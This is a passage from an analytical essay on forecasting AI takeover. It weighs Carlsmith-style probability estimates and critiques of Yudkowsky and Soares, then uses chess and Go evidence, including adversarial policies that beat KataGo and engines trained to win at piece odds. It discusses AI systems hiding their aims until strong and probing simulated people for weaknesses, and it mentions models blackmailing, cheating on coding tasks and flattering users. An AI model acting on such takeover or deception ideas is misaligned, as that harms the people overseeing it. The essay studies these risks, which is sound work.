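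Carlsmith tried to allow for Yudkowsky's criticism. He notes that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, since someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He therefore treats 5% as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for the missing routes. He also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is a weak check, because he was trying to keep his numbers consistent. But he points out that using fewer premises can hide how many things a conclusion depends on. Someone who gives only a single figure, such as a 90% chance of takeover, is still relying on every condition that takeover requires.

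The estimate is very sensitive to small changes. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also found that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Modest increases in the first five probabilities, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, are enough to double the result.

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, put in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%. This is some evidence that the numbers weren't peculiar to Carlsmith. But both men used the same list of premises, so if the list makes people's answers too low, it would have affected them both. One reader of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% estimate implies about 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen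 by 2070, which seemed far too high to that reader. Carlsmith had doubts in the other direction, because the argument felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future were generally wrong.

### Five ways to avoid a takeover

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog made a similar estimate in a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He listed five things that could prevent catastrophe and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had failed. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares also works, checked this account of them with him:

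- Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power (10%).
- Ordinary training makes such systems safe enough (70%).
- Better methods make them safe (70%).
- People catch the systems behaving dangerously and shut them down worldwide (60%).
- The systems turn out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

For a catastrophe to happen, all five have to fail:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

The blogger doesn't find this figure comforting. He thinks it means people are more likely to die because of a misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident.

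Harms thinks the estimate makes all three of Yudkowsky's errors. The blogger had said he was explicitly assuming that the earlier safeguards had failed, but Harms replies that stating this assumption doesn't guarantee that he adjusted the later probabilities enough. For example, if ordinary training failed to make AI safe, that would suggest the problem was harder than the blogger believed, and better methods might fail too. Lowering the third probability from 70% to 50% and the fourth from 60% to 40% would raise the result from 2.6% to 6.5%.

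Harms also lists routes to disaster that the stages leave out. People might misuse an AI that obeys them, which the blogger had estimated separately at about 8%. A single rogue system might hold humanity hostage even if nearly all the others were safe. People might also lose power gradually as they tried to keep up with AI competitors. The rogue system would count as takeover and the gradual loss of power might, but human misuse wouldn't, since people would remain in control.

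The blogger's list also divides the alternative to catastrophe into separate possibilities, which according to support theory lowers people's estimates of catastrophe. But a list can just as easily raise those estimates. Harms imagines someone who asks whether humanity will survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and gives each year a modest-sounding 99%. The chance of surviving all hundred years would then be 37%. In both cases, the number of stages affects the answer, although the choice of stages is not evidence about AI.

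### Alien motives and untestable theories

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, object both to what Yudkowsky and Soares think AI systems will want and to how the two defend their theory. Only the second objection, which is about testability, concerns forecasting itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will give AI systems strange preferences that nobody intended. Their book's online appendix supports this with cases of models blackmailing people, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are rare and look human rather than alien. They also reject the book's comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection can only change an organism's genes, which contain nothing the organism learns during its life, whereas training adjusts the whole neural network directly. They think training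 is more like a child growing up in a culture where everyone considers lending at interest immoral, since the child will very probably come to agree.

S.K., who annotated the essay point by point, cites GPT-4o's fascination with spirals as an example of a nonhuman motive. S.K. also argues that humanlike motives wouldn't be reassuring, given what the Nazis did. The second reply is stronger because takeover requires only that an AI wants something it can't get while people remain in control, and ambitious humans have often wanted such things.

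The dispute over motives is about how likely an AI is to attempt a takeover. People could still disagree about that even if they could predict a superior planner's every move once they knew its goal.

Barnett and colleagues want Yudkowsky and Soares's theory to make testable predictions about AI systems that come before superintelligence. They say it would be unreasonable to demand proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness tells us little about its motives, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could be equally suspicious of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, since a poisoner might do the same. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to predict how easy it would be to make language models behave well, then said this had always been compatible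 with their theory.

One reader of the essay replied that logical arguments are evidence too, and that there are good reasons to expect the dangerous behaviour to appear only in very capable systems. S.K. similarly notes that no known model could take over or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying. This reasonably explains why takeover attempts would be rare so far, even if the theory were true. But a logical argument depends on its premises, and a premise about what training does to an AI's motives needs empirical evidence.

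Nor can anyone count bad behaviour as support for a theory while giving good behaviour no weight at all. Suppose someone is 50% confident that AI systems have dangerous hidden aims. They expect a particular test to reveal misbehaviour 30% of the time if this is true and 10% of the time if it is false. If the test reveals misbehaviour, their confidence should rise to 75%. If it doesn't, their confidence should fall to:

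(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 44%

If Yudkowsky and Soares cite misbehaviour as evidence for their theory, they must count good behaviour as evidence against it, though they can say that this evidence is weak.

Whether we will have better tests in time depends partly on how gradually AI systems become powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers will have only one try at alignment and must get it right before any AI is strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI systems are about as powerful as Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. People could then observe what fairly powerful systems do and correct problems. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the lack of a decisive test is part of the danger and not a sign of bad faith, though defenders of a false theory could give the same excuse.

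### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen wants people who predict disaster to write down a formal model. His Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) responds to a paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, which argued that evolution would probably favour AI systems over people. Cowen couldn't see why Hendrycks found the verbal argument so powerful, and said he could have built a model, since evolutionary biology and economics are full of them.

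*A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* quotes Cowen's stronger complaint, on the podcast *EconTalk*, that after some 20 years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done". The paper offers a simple model in reply. Others pointed to existing models, such as Cotra's, which forecasts when human-level AI will arrive from the computing power it would need. But a forecast of when such AI will arrive doesn't show that it would take over. Carlsmith's argument comes closer to what Cowen asked for, because its assumptions are stated as six premises from which the conclusion follows.

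The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* describes a betting market on whether Cowen would publicly agree by October 2023 that someone had built a suitable model. One commenter imagines asking, ten million years ago, for a mathematical model of the threat that chimpanzees' descendants might pose to those of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend to extrapolate. Anyone who had foreseen the danger would have had to tell a speculative story about chimpanzees' descendants inventing weapons.

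This is a good reply to anyone who demands a model tested against data, since there is no earlier data on some real dangers, but it doesn't justify leaving assumptions unstated. The example also benefits from hindsight. Ten million years ago, someone could have told a story about almost any pair of species, and nearly all of those stories would have been wrong.

A precise formal model can still be uninformative. Ismail's proof that superhuman AI can't exist has an advantage over a verbal argument because its key assumptions are easy to find, but it provides no evidence that those assumptions are true.

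### Whether "the stronger player wins" is testable

A defender of the Stockfish reply can say that its main claim, that the stronger player usually wins, passes the test set by Barnett and colleagues. The claim makes predictions about existing players, and chess tournaments test them regularly. If stronger players kept scoring far less than the Elo formula predicts, people would abandon the formula, but its predictions were close in Milvang's tournament data.

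Outside chess, the claim is testable only if we can measure strength without looking at who won. To test it for AI, researchers could choose a measure of general planning ability in advance, then check whether systems that score higher get better results against human opponents in business or negotiation. If large gains in ability brought little advantage, that would count against the forecast that a superintelligence would win.

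These tests would support a general rule, but takeover would be an extreme case of it, a contest against all of humanity with much higher stakes and a much larger gap in ability. A forecaster would have to extend the rule that far. The only direct test is to build a superintelligence and see what happens, which is what people who warn of takeover want to prevent.

### Which complaints apply to which claims

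The objection that added details make a story less likely applies most strongly to exact paths and to detailed scenarios offered as predictions. An outline with a few broad stages loses less probability, and how much it loses depends on whether takeover could happen without those stages. If nearly every takeover would involve AI systems hiding their aims, including that stage barely lowers the outline's probability. Specifying the company where the AI starts would lower it a great deal.

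An outcome forecast doesn't include any steps, so the arithmetic doesn't apply to it directly. But the psychological findings may still apply to the forecaster. Reading many vivid takeover stories may inflate someone's estimate, even if they no longer believe any particular story, and reading mostly lists of safeguards may make it too low.

Outcome forecasts are harder to test. The forecast "AI will take over eventually" could go unrefuted for centuries, but adding a date or a probability gives people something to check. The complaint about motives applies to both outlines and outcome forecasts, because both require an AI that would try to take over.

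Outlines are easier to test because some of their stages would be visible before any takeover. Karnofsky's outline, for example, assumes that companies will run enormous numbers of AI systems. If AI became able to do most human work and companies still ran only a few thousand copies, we would have good reason to doubt his outline.

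## How much of a stronger chess player's game a weaker player can foresee

People have recorded millions of chess games between players of known strength, so we can check how much of a stronger player's game a weaker one could foresee. In ordinary games both sides start with the same pieces, so the stronger player has to win by playing better.

### Guessing the next move

Yudkowsky said that if he had to guess Kasparov's next move, he would pick the move he himself thought was best. Weaker players who guess an engine's moves this way will be right as often as they would have chosen the same move as the engine.

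Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, measured this for tournament players. They had Rybka 3, the top-rated engine of the late 2000s, rank the available moves in each position and compared its first choice with the move the human played. They left out the first eight moves of each game and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. They also estimated how much worse the human's move was, in pawns, counting errors for less when one side was already ahead. For games from 2006 to 2009, they found:

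| Players' rating | Chose the engine's first move | Average loss per move |
|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.137 pawns |
| 2000 | 46.1% | 0.115 pawns |
| 2300 | 50.3% | 0.088 pawns |
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 pawns |

A player rated 1600 is a club player, and one rated 2700 is among the best few dozen in the world. Under the Elo formula, the club player's expected score against the elite player is about 0.002 points per game, yet the elite player chooses the engine's move only 13 percentage points more often. The elite player wins partly because their other moves are better too. When the club players departed from the engine's choice, their positions worsened by about 0.24 pawns on average, compared with about 0.13 for the elite players.

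So an ordinary player might guess more than 40% of a strong engine's moves. But these players were trying to win, not to guess an engine's moves, and the positions came from their own games. An engine's games might contain more positions in which human instincts fail. However, a wrong guess doesn't always show a lack of understanding. Regan and Haworth point out that if five moves are almost equally good, each should have about a 20% chance of being played. In that case, nobody could do much better than pick one of the five.

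Guessing a whole game is still hopeless. Even at the elite players' 56.3% accuracy per move, the chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is about one in ten billion.

A large record of an engine's games doesn't help much to predict its moves either. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) describes 100,000 games between copies of Stockfish. By the paper's measure of diversity, moves 15 to 20 of these games varied as much as if there were about 98,000 different, equally common sequences. Someone who had studied all the other games would therefore have had little chance of finding the next game's sequence among them.

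### Stronger players are not always harder to guess

A study of online chess casts some doubt on the idea, suggested by Vingean uncertainty, that stronger players' moves should be harder to guess. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a family of programs trained to predict people's moves. Each version learned from 12 million games by players at one level. The weakest, Maia 1100, imitates players rated about 1100, well below average on the site the games came from.

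The researchers gave Maia and several engines the same positions and counted how often they chose the same move. They used versions of Leela from different stages of its training, and limited how many moves ahead Stockfish could search:

| Engine | Agreement with Maia 1100 |
|---|---|
| Leela, internal rating 1000 | 32% |
| Leela, internal rating 1600 | 39% |
| Leela, internal rating 2200 | 48% |
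| Leela, internal rating 2700 | 54% |
| Leela, internal rating 3200 | 57% |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 43% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 38% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 42% |

As Leela got stronger, it agreed with the imitation amateur more often. Leela started by playing at random, and random moves are hard to guess. A strong player is easier to predict because it rules out most legal moves as bad. Stockfish's results barely changed with search depth, which fits Yudkowsky's remark that his guesses would be the same for Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster.

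These results are consistent with Vinge's principle, which is only that a weaker player can't predict a stronger one *exactly*. But they don't fit the idea that moves get steadily harder to guess as the player gets stronger. The comparison somewhat overstates amateurs' ability, because Maia chooses the move it rates as most typical of a whole population. That move is probably better than any one amateur's guess, since different people make different mistakes.

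Stronger players also find it hard to predict weaker ones. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Stockfish matched human moves only 33–41% of the time, and the prediction program Maia at best 52.9%. Maia-3 now reaches 57.1% on positions where Maia-2 scored 52.0% (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, *Chessformer*, 2026). The program in *Otter* (2026) is right 54.7% of the time for players rated up to 1600 and 57.1% for those above 2000, so here too the better players are slightly easier to predict. Perfect prediction is impossible because the same amateur won't always make the same choice in the same position (*Learning to Imitate with Less*, 2025). So a forecaster can fail to guess someone's next move without being out-planned.

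The correct guesses may also be the least useful. All the programs that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested predicted moves more accurately when one move was much better than the rest, and such a move is often obvious, like recapturing a piece. An amateur might guess half of an engine's moves and still miss most of the moves that decided the game.

Totals are much easier to forecast than single moves. According to *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026), FIDE relies on this to catch cheats, using a system Regan developed. For each position, the system estimates the chance that an honest player of a given rating would choose the engine's first move. It then adds up these chances and compares the total with the player's actual number of matches. If an honest player has a 50% chance of a match in each of 400 positions, the expected number of matches is 200, with a standard deviation of 10. The system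 raises a flag at around four standard deviations, so 240 matches would look suspicious. An honest player's total would almost certainly be between 160 and 240, even though nobody could say which moves would match.

### Winning by familiar means

The essayist who would bet their life savings on AlphaZero also argues that it wins by doing what human players do, but better. It controls the centre, captures pieces, protects its king and restricts the opponent's options. If that is right, people who could not have predicted its moves might still have predicted the outline of its games.

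The essayist cites AlphaZero, which learned entirely by playing against itself yet rediscovered openings that people have played for hundreds of years. Experts can usually explain why one of its moves is a leading candidate, and many of the exceptions make sense once they have played out a few variations. Players also learned no secret shortcut to victory from it. They now push the pawns near the edge of the board a little more often and worry a little less about sacrificing pawns to restrict their opponent, but the accuracy of play in world championship matches has not jumped.

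The last point is ambiguous, because human play would also have changed little if AlphaZero had better methods that people couldn't learn. The breadth of the outline is a bigger problem. Every competent player, including the one who loses, tries to control the centre and protect the king. A prediction that the winner will use its pieces well and keep its king safe fits a great many games, and the opponent can learn almost nothing from it about what to prevent.

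In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's neural network. They chose concepts that a computer can calculate, such as whether a player has both bishops or how safe the king is, and recorded the network's activity for up to 100,000 positions. For each concept, they fitted a simple formula that estimated its value from this activity, then tested the formula on new positions. As AlphaZero trained, the formulas became accurate for many concepts. The relative piece values that best explained the network's evaluations of positions also approached the ones beginners learn, in which a queen is worth much more than a rook and a rook much more than a pawn.

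This shows that the network contains information about human concepts, but not that it uses them as people do. McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns they found in its later layers, and as AlphaZero grew stronger, its activity predicted Stockfish's measure of threats less accurately. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. These programs may start from familiar ideas but rely on others by the time they choose a move.

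AlphaZero's openings show more directly how a rough forecast can succeed where an exact one fails. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies on the third move that many experts consider equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Each time, the network ended up giving one of the two replies a probability of 86–93%, but two networks settled on one reply and two on the other. A forecaster who predicted only "a main line that grandmasters already play" would have been right about all four networks, while one who named a specific reply would have been right about two.

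### Explaining a game afterwards

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of McGrath's co-authors, compared versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. Each version played 100 games against one with twice as much training:

- After 32,000 training steps, it won all 100 games against the version with 16,000. Kramnik thought the weaker version had only a crude idea of what the pieces were worth and lost material in complicated exchanges.
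- After 64,000 steps, it won 79 games and lost one against the version with 32,000. He thought it understood king safety better, so its opponent underestimated its attacks.
- After 128,000 steps, it won 52 games and lost eight against the version with 64,000. It could tell which attacks would work, so it sometimes accepted sacrificed pieces, defended, and won with the extra material.

These are real outlines, since they are short, differ from one another, and could each have been wrong. But Kramnik wrote them after studying the games, and explaining a win is much easier than predicting how it will happen. He is also a far better player than most forecasters.

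*Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012) describes a magazine feature, "Solitaire Chess", that comes closer to testing foresight. Before each of the winner's moves, readers choose a move themselves and score points according to how good it is. But they see each new position before choosing again, so they never have to predict the whole game in advance.

To test whether weaker players can foresee a game in outline, researchers could ask them to write a few sentences beforehand about how the stronger player will win. Judges would score how well each account fits that game and other games by the same stronger player. If an account fitted the other games just as well, the weaker player had foreseen the stronger player's general style but nothing specific to that game.

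### Plans that grandmasters missed

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They searched its network for patterns of activity that distinguished the plans it chose from those it rejected. To keep only ideas that could be taught, they tested whether examples of each one improved a weaker version of AlphaZero, and this test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because those patterns were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

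They turned the surviving ideas into puzzles for four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The grandmasters first tried some puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas:

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
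| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they found AlphaZero's move in 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. The 25% is far below the 56% rate at which elite players matched Rybka, but the researchers had chosen unusual positions, and included only ones where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The 25% therefore measures only how well the best humans do when AlphaZero's play is strange, and can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

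In one position, most players would continue the attack on Black's weakened king. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to slowly regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, the only plan that kept its advantage. In another position, a grandmaster immediately put a bishop on a sensible square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up its queen several moves later and come out better. An outline based on the usual principles, such as not trading a queen for less valuable pieces, would have missed this plan.

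The improvement after studying is less certain. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 ideas tested, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Four people is a very small sample, nobody took the second test without the teaching, and the new puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters might also have just learned to look for odd moves.

If the grandmasters did learn something, AlphaZero's plans are unlike the things Vinge thought nobody could explain to a goldfish. That helps people who want to understand what happened, but it helps a forecaster much less, because the grandmasters improved only after they saw AlphaZero's solutions.

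### Go and move 37

Commenters on the essay about AlphaZero objected that Go looks different from chess. One suggested comparing noughts and crosses, chess and Go, which offer increasingly rich possibilities. People know exactly how a perfect player would play noughts and crosses, and can always draw. They lose to the best chess programs but recognize most of what those programs do. If Go programs surprise people more than chess programs do, a superintelligence acting in the world might surprise them even more.

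The usual example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, and Schut and colleagues cite it as a prominent example of machine knowledge that people lacked. But one move doesn't show how often Go programs surprise experts, and chess programs have made astonishing moves too. A better comparison would measure how often Go players of different strengths choose a top program's move, as Regan and Haworth did for chess.

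Another observation from that match casts more doubt on whether weaker players can foresee the outline of a stronger player's game. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, wrote that AlphaGo's games seemed to look evenly balanced to human players until it won. If so, experts couldn't see the main stages of its victory even as they watched. The same might be true of a takeover, and then people waiting for an early stage that everyone could recognize would wait too long. But Yudkowsky wrote this after only two games, and added a note that AlphaGo's loss in the fourth had at least partly invalidated it. Kramnik had hundreds of AlphaZero's games to study, and Go experts with as many of AlphaGo's might have recognized its advantage earlier.

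### Picking the wrong favourite

Before the match, Lee was confident that he would win. He lost four games to one. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion 5–0 the previous October, but Lee was a much stronger player, and the program kept improving during the five months between the matches.

Lee was right that the stronger player usually wins, but he misjudged who was stronger, and that kind of error can reverse a confident forecast. A player who thinks they are 300 Elo points stronger than a program should expect to win about 85% of the games and to have a 97% chance of winning a five-game match. If they are actually 300 points weaker, their chance of winning the match is 3%.

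A system's past record can become outdated in the same way. Stockfish has long been the usual champion of computer chess. Monroe and colleagues raised Leela's strength by more than 100 rating points by fitting it with a new kind of neural network, while 14 months of work between two versions of Stockfish had added about 46. Leela then beat Stockfish in the final of a 32-engine cup and finished ahead of it in two larger tournaments. A 100-point rating gap gives the stronger side an average of only 0.64 points per game, so an advance of that size matters most between close rivals, where it is enough to make the old favourite the wrong choice.

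Someone forecasting a struggle between people and AI systems has the same problem and has no ratings to help. The chess evidence supports the claim that the stronger side will probably win much better than any claim about when AI systems will become the stronger side.

### Beating a superhuman program with bad Go

Even someone who correctly judges which player is stronger can wrongly predict who will win. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. They won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The method also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

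An Elo forecast uses one number for each player, so it works badly when one player has a weakness that a particular opponent knows how to exploit. KataGo had such a weakness, and a forecaster who knew only that KataGo played far better Go than the opponent that exploited it would have picked the wrong winner almost every time.

Wang and colleagues found that the main weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained against the attack. Training a superhuman system against known attacks can therefore leave it open to people who look for new ones.

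This is some comfort, since a superior planner might also have a weakness that much weaker opponents could exploit. However, the researchers found KataGo's weakness by training a program against it, and KataGo couldn't change how it played in response, whereas a superior planner might. An AI system that was worse than people at most things might likewise defeat them if it found a weakness in how they respond, and it could look for one by practising against simulated people.

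### Positions that Stockfish misjudges

Stockfish also makes mistakes that beginners can see. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them, so Black can move the king back and forth for the rest of the game. Chess players call this a fortress. A person can see that the game will be a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as a win for White. It corrects itself only when its search gets close enough to a draw under the fifty-move rule, which applies after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. According to the essay, Leela does no better.

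In such a position, the weaker player's forecast of the result is more accurate than the stronger player's. But fortresses, like the composed problems that engines struggle with, are too rare to make Stockfish easy to beat. One reader explains that developers accept a change to Stockfish only after test games against an earlier version. Code to recognize fortresses has not historically added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The testing is good at removing weaknesses that often cost games, but it may not remove those that rarely do.

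KataGo's weakness must also have been rare in ordinary games, or KataGo would have lost too many of them to become superhuman. The weakness mattered because opponents could steer the game towards it. Stockfish's opponents would need to reach a fortress before they lost, and even then they would usually only draw. A weakness in a superior planner should therefore change a forecast of who wins much more if the weaker side can bring about the situation that exposes it.

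## What happens when the stronger player starts with fewer pieces

An AI that tried to take over would probably start with far fewer resources than the people trying to stop it. Governments have armies, factories and power stations, while the AI might have only the computers it runs on. Elo ratings alone can't predict who would win such a contest, because they come from games in which both sides start with the same pieces. A forecaster also needs to know how much extra skill makes up for a given shortage of resources.

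Chess players can use odds games, in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces, to measure how many rating points a piece is worth. If two players rated 600 points apart score equally when the stronger one starts without a knight, the knight is worth 600 points between them.

### An amateur against Stockfish

titotal wanted to test an argument by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and thought it pointless to go into the details of a fight that the amateur couldn't expect to win. titotal, whose rating is about 1100, set out to discover how many pieces Stockfish 14 would have to give up before an amateur could beat it. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gives titotal about one chance in 1.3 million.

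The games took place on Lichess, a free chess website, against its strongest computer setting:

| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results | Equivalent rating |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | Lost only one game of ten | 3900 |
| Two bishops | Two wins and two losses | 3549 |
| Rook | A draw after about 20 losses, and a win some 30 games later | 2750 |
| Knight | Lost every game | None given |

The last column is titotal's estimate of the rating a player would need to do as well against Stockfish with equal pieces. By this measure, the missing queen was worth about 2,800 rating points to titotal, and the missing rook about 1,650. These figures are rough because one row comes from only four games.

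The gap between the rook and the two bishops is surprising, because beginners learn to count a bishop as three pawns and a rook as five, which makes two bishops worth only one pawn more than a rook. titotal's explanation is that a rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game, so during the opening Stockfish was in effect playing with equal pieces. An advantage in resources is worth less if its owner can't use it early enough, and most of titotal's advantage had gone by the time the extra rook came into play.

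A knight's head start is worth less to someone who plays badly. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that it is worth around a thousand rating points when the weaker player is an international master (a title one step below grandmaster). When Kaufman, rated about 2400, gave his students a knight's head start, he was evenly matched with those rated about 1800, so the knight was worth about 600 points. Between average eight-year-olds it might be worth 50, because both will soon lose pieces by accident.

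titotal concluded that brains don't always beat brawn. The argument that a superior planner would find a way around any shortage of resources would also imply that Stockfish could beat an amateur without its queen, and it couldn't. If people discovered a rogue AI early, it might be much cleverer than they were and still lose. titotal adds that people might also defeat it with the help of a less intelligent AI that they could control. One reader replied that an AI good at deception wouldn't let anyone discover it while it was weak. titotal accepts that the experiment says very little about what would count as an extra queen in a real conflict.

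### An engine built for equal games

Many readers thought that titotal had tested the wrong engine. Stockfish's developers tune it for games with equal pieces, and it chooses moves assuming that its opponent will find the best reply. That is sensible against another engine, but when Stockfish is a queen down, nearly every move loses against the best replies, and it doesn't calculate which losing move is most likely to confuse an amateur. A human player in the same position would set traps. After the rook games, titotal also wrote that a grandmaster might do better there than Stockfish by choosing problems that a weak player would find hard.

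In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, the forum poster M ANSARI also says that full-strength Stockfish is quite easy to beat when it starts without its queen, but calls a specially trained engine "a totally different ball game".

Leela had a similar weakness at first. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), published by the Leela Chess Zero project, reports that the engine's ordinary neural networks played much worse as more pieces were removed. Without its bishops, Leela neglected weaknesses in its pawns, as though the bishops were still there to cover them. These networks had learned from games in which both sides started with every piece, so positions with pieces missing from the start were unlike most of their training data.

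### Teaching an engine to expect mistakes

The Leela developers fixed this in three stages. They began with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine assume its opponent is weaker than the engine. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated that, with contempt, Leela without its queen played at about 1800 on Lichess's rating scale in rapid games (roughly 10 to 25 minutes per player).

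Next, the developers trained networks specially for odds games, as several of the people involved describe in Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. The network in training always plays with a piece missing, against a network that imitates people, such as Maia. Because the two never swap sides, it learns how to play the short-handed side well and how people play the other one. The developers generated between 100,000 and 500,000 games for each network, whereas starting from scratch would have taken millions.

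The third change was to the search, the part of the engine that looks ahead. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that Leela's ordinary search played worse at queen odds when it examined too many positions. Suppose the engine is considering a trap. The opponent has a natural reply that loses a rook and a strange-looking one that escapes. As the search finds that the strange reply is better for the opponent, it spends more and more of its time on that reply. It then rejects the trap, although most people would have fallen into it.

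Joshi's version stops adjusting after a small, fixed number of looks at the opponent's options. If 70% of those looks went to the natural reply, the search goes on assuming that the opponent will choose it 70% of the time, however bad it turns out to be. The engine still examines its own moves as deeply as it can. Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
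|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The new search added about 150 rating points against people online. But if the search assumes too weak an opponent, the engine will rely on mistakes that the opponent doesn't make. Newer versions therefore mix the two kinds of search.

The important difference for a takeover forecast is how much the stronger side knows about the weaker one. Stockfish played titotal as if titotal were another Stockfish. An AI that had learned from an enormous record of human behaviour would be unlikely to make that mistake about people.

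### Grandmasters with an extra knight or rook

*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports how two engines did against grandmasters at knight odds. Komodo Dragon, one of the best engines before Leela's odds versions, won three games, drew eight and lost ten across three rapid matches. The newly trained Leela won 14 games, drew two and lost two in an unofficial match against Aleksandr Lenderman. Komodo scored 33% and Leela 83%, which would be an improvement of 400 Elo points if the grandmasters were equally strong.

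Kaufman, who now tunes the Leela odds programs and runs them on his home computers, gave more results in April 2025 in a reply to M ANSARI. Players from the world's top fifty had by then played about 180 blitz games against Leela, which started without a knight. Each side had three or five minutes, plus a few extra seconds per move. The human players drew about 15% of the games and won none. Leela had also beaten the grandmaster Danny Gormally 29 to 1 when starting without a rook.

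Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest blitz players, lost a knight-odds match to the chess engine Leela 14–2. He then played 14 games with an extra rook. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura won two, drew five and lost seven, even though he also had the advantage of moving first in eight of them. Nakamura had expected the extra rook to help him much more than it did.

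People did better with more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) announced the first knight-odds match at classical speed. The grandmaster had an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved almost instantly. Benjamin won two games, lost one and drew five, though the match took place shortly before the developers added Joshi's search.

### The Jerusalem tournament

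In the most careful test at rook odds, 19 strong players faced the chess engine Leela at a club in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* says that, for decades, an extra rook had obviously been enough for a master to beat a superhuman engine in a classical game. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, with cash prizes for wins and draws. Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, running up to 12 games at once.

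Leela played 31 games at rook odds, winning 18, drawing eight and losing five. It scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%, which corresponds to a 155-point rating lead under the Elo formula. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, so it played like someone rated 2321 who had all their pieces. That is just above 2300, the rating at which FIDE awards its third-highest title, FIDE Master.

The figure may be too low. Twelve of the 17 people who played at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise. Leela also tends to accept an early draw by repetition when the opening has gone badly for it. Weaker players took those draws while stronger players played on, so Leela's performance rating rose to 2417 against titled players, who were rated 2150 or more.

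People had to play almost perfectly to beat Leela. Lichess rates the accuracy of each player's moves against Stockfish's evaluations, and every winner scored at least 97%. Some players lost with 90–92%. Leela reduced its disadvantage little by little until the human made a serious error that made the game close, and then it usually won through the human's further small errors.

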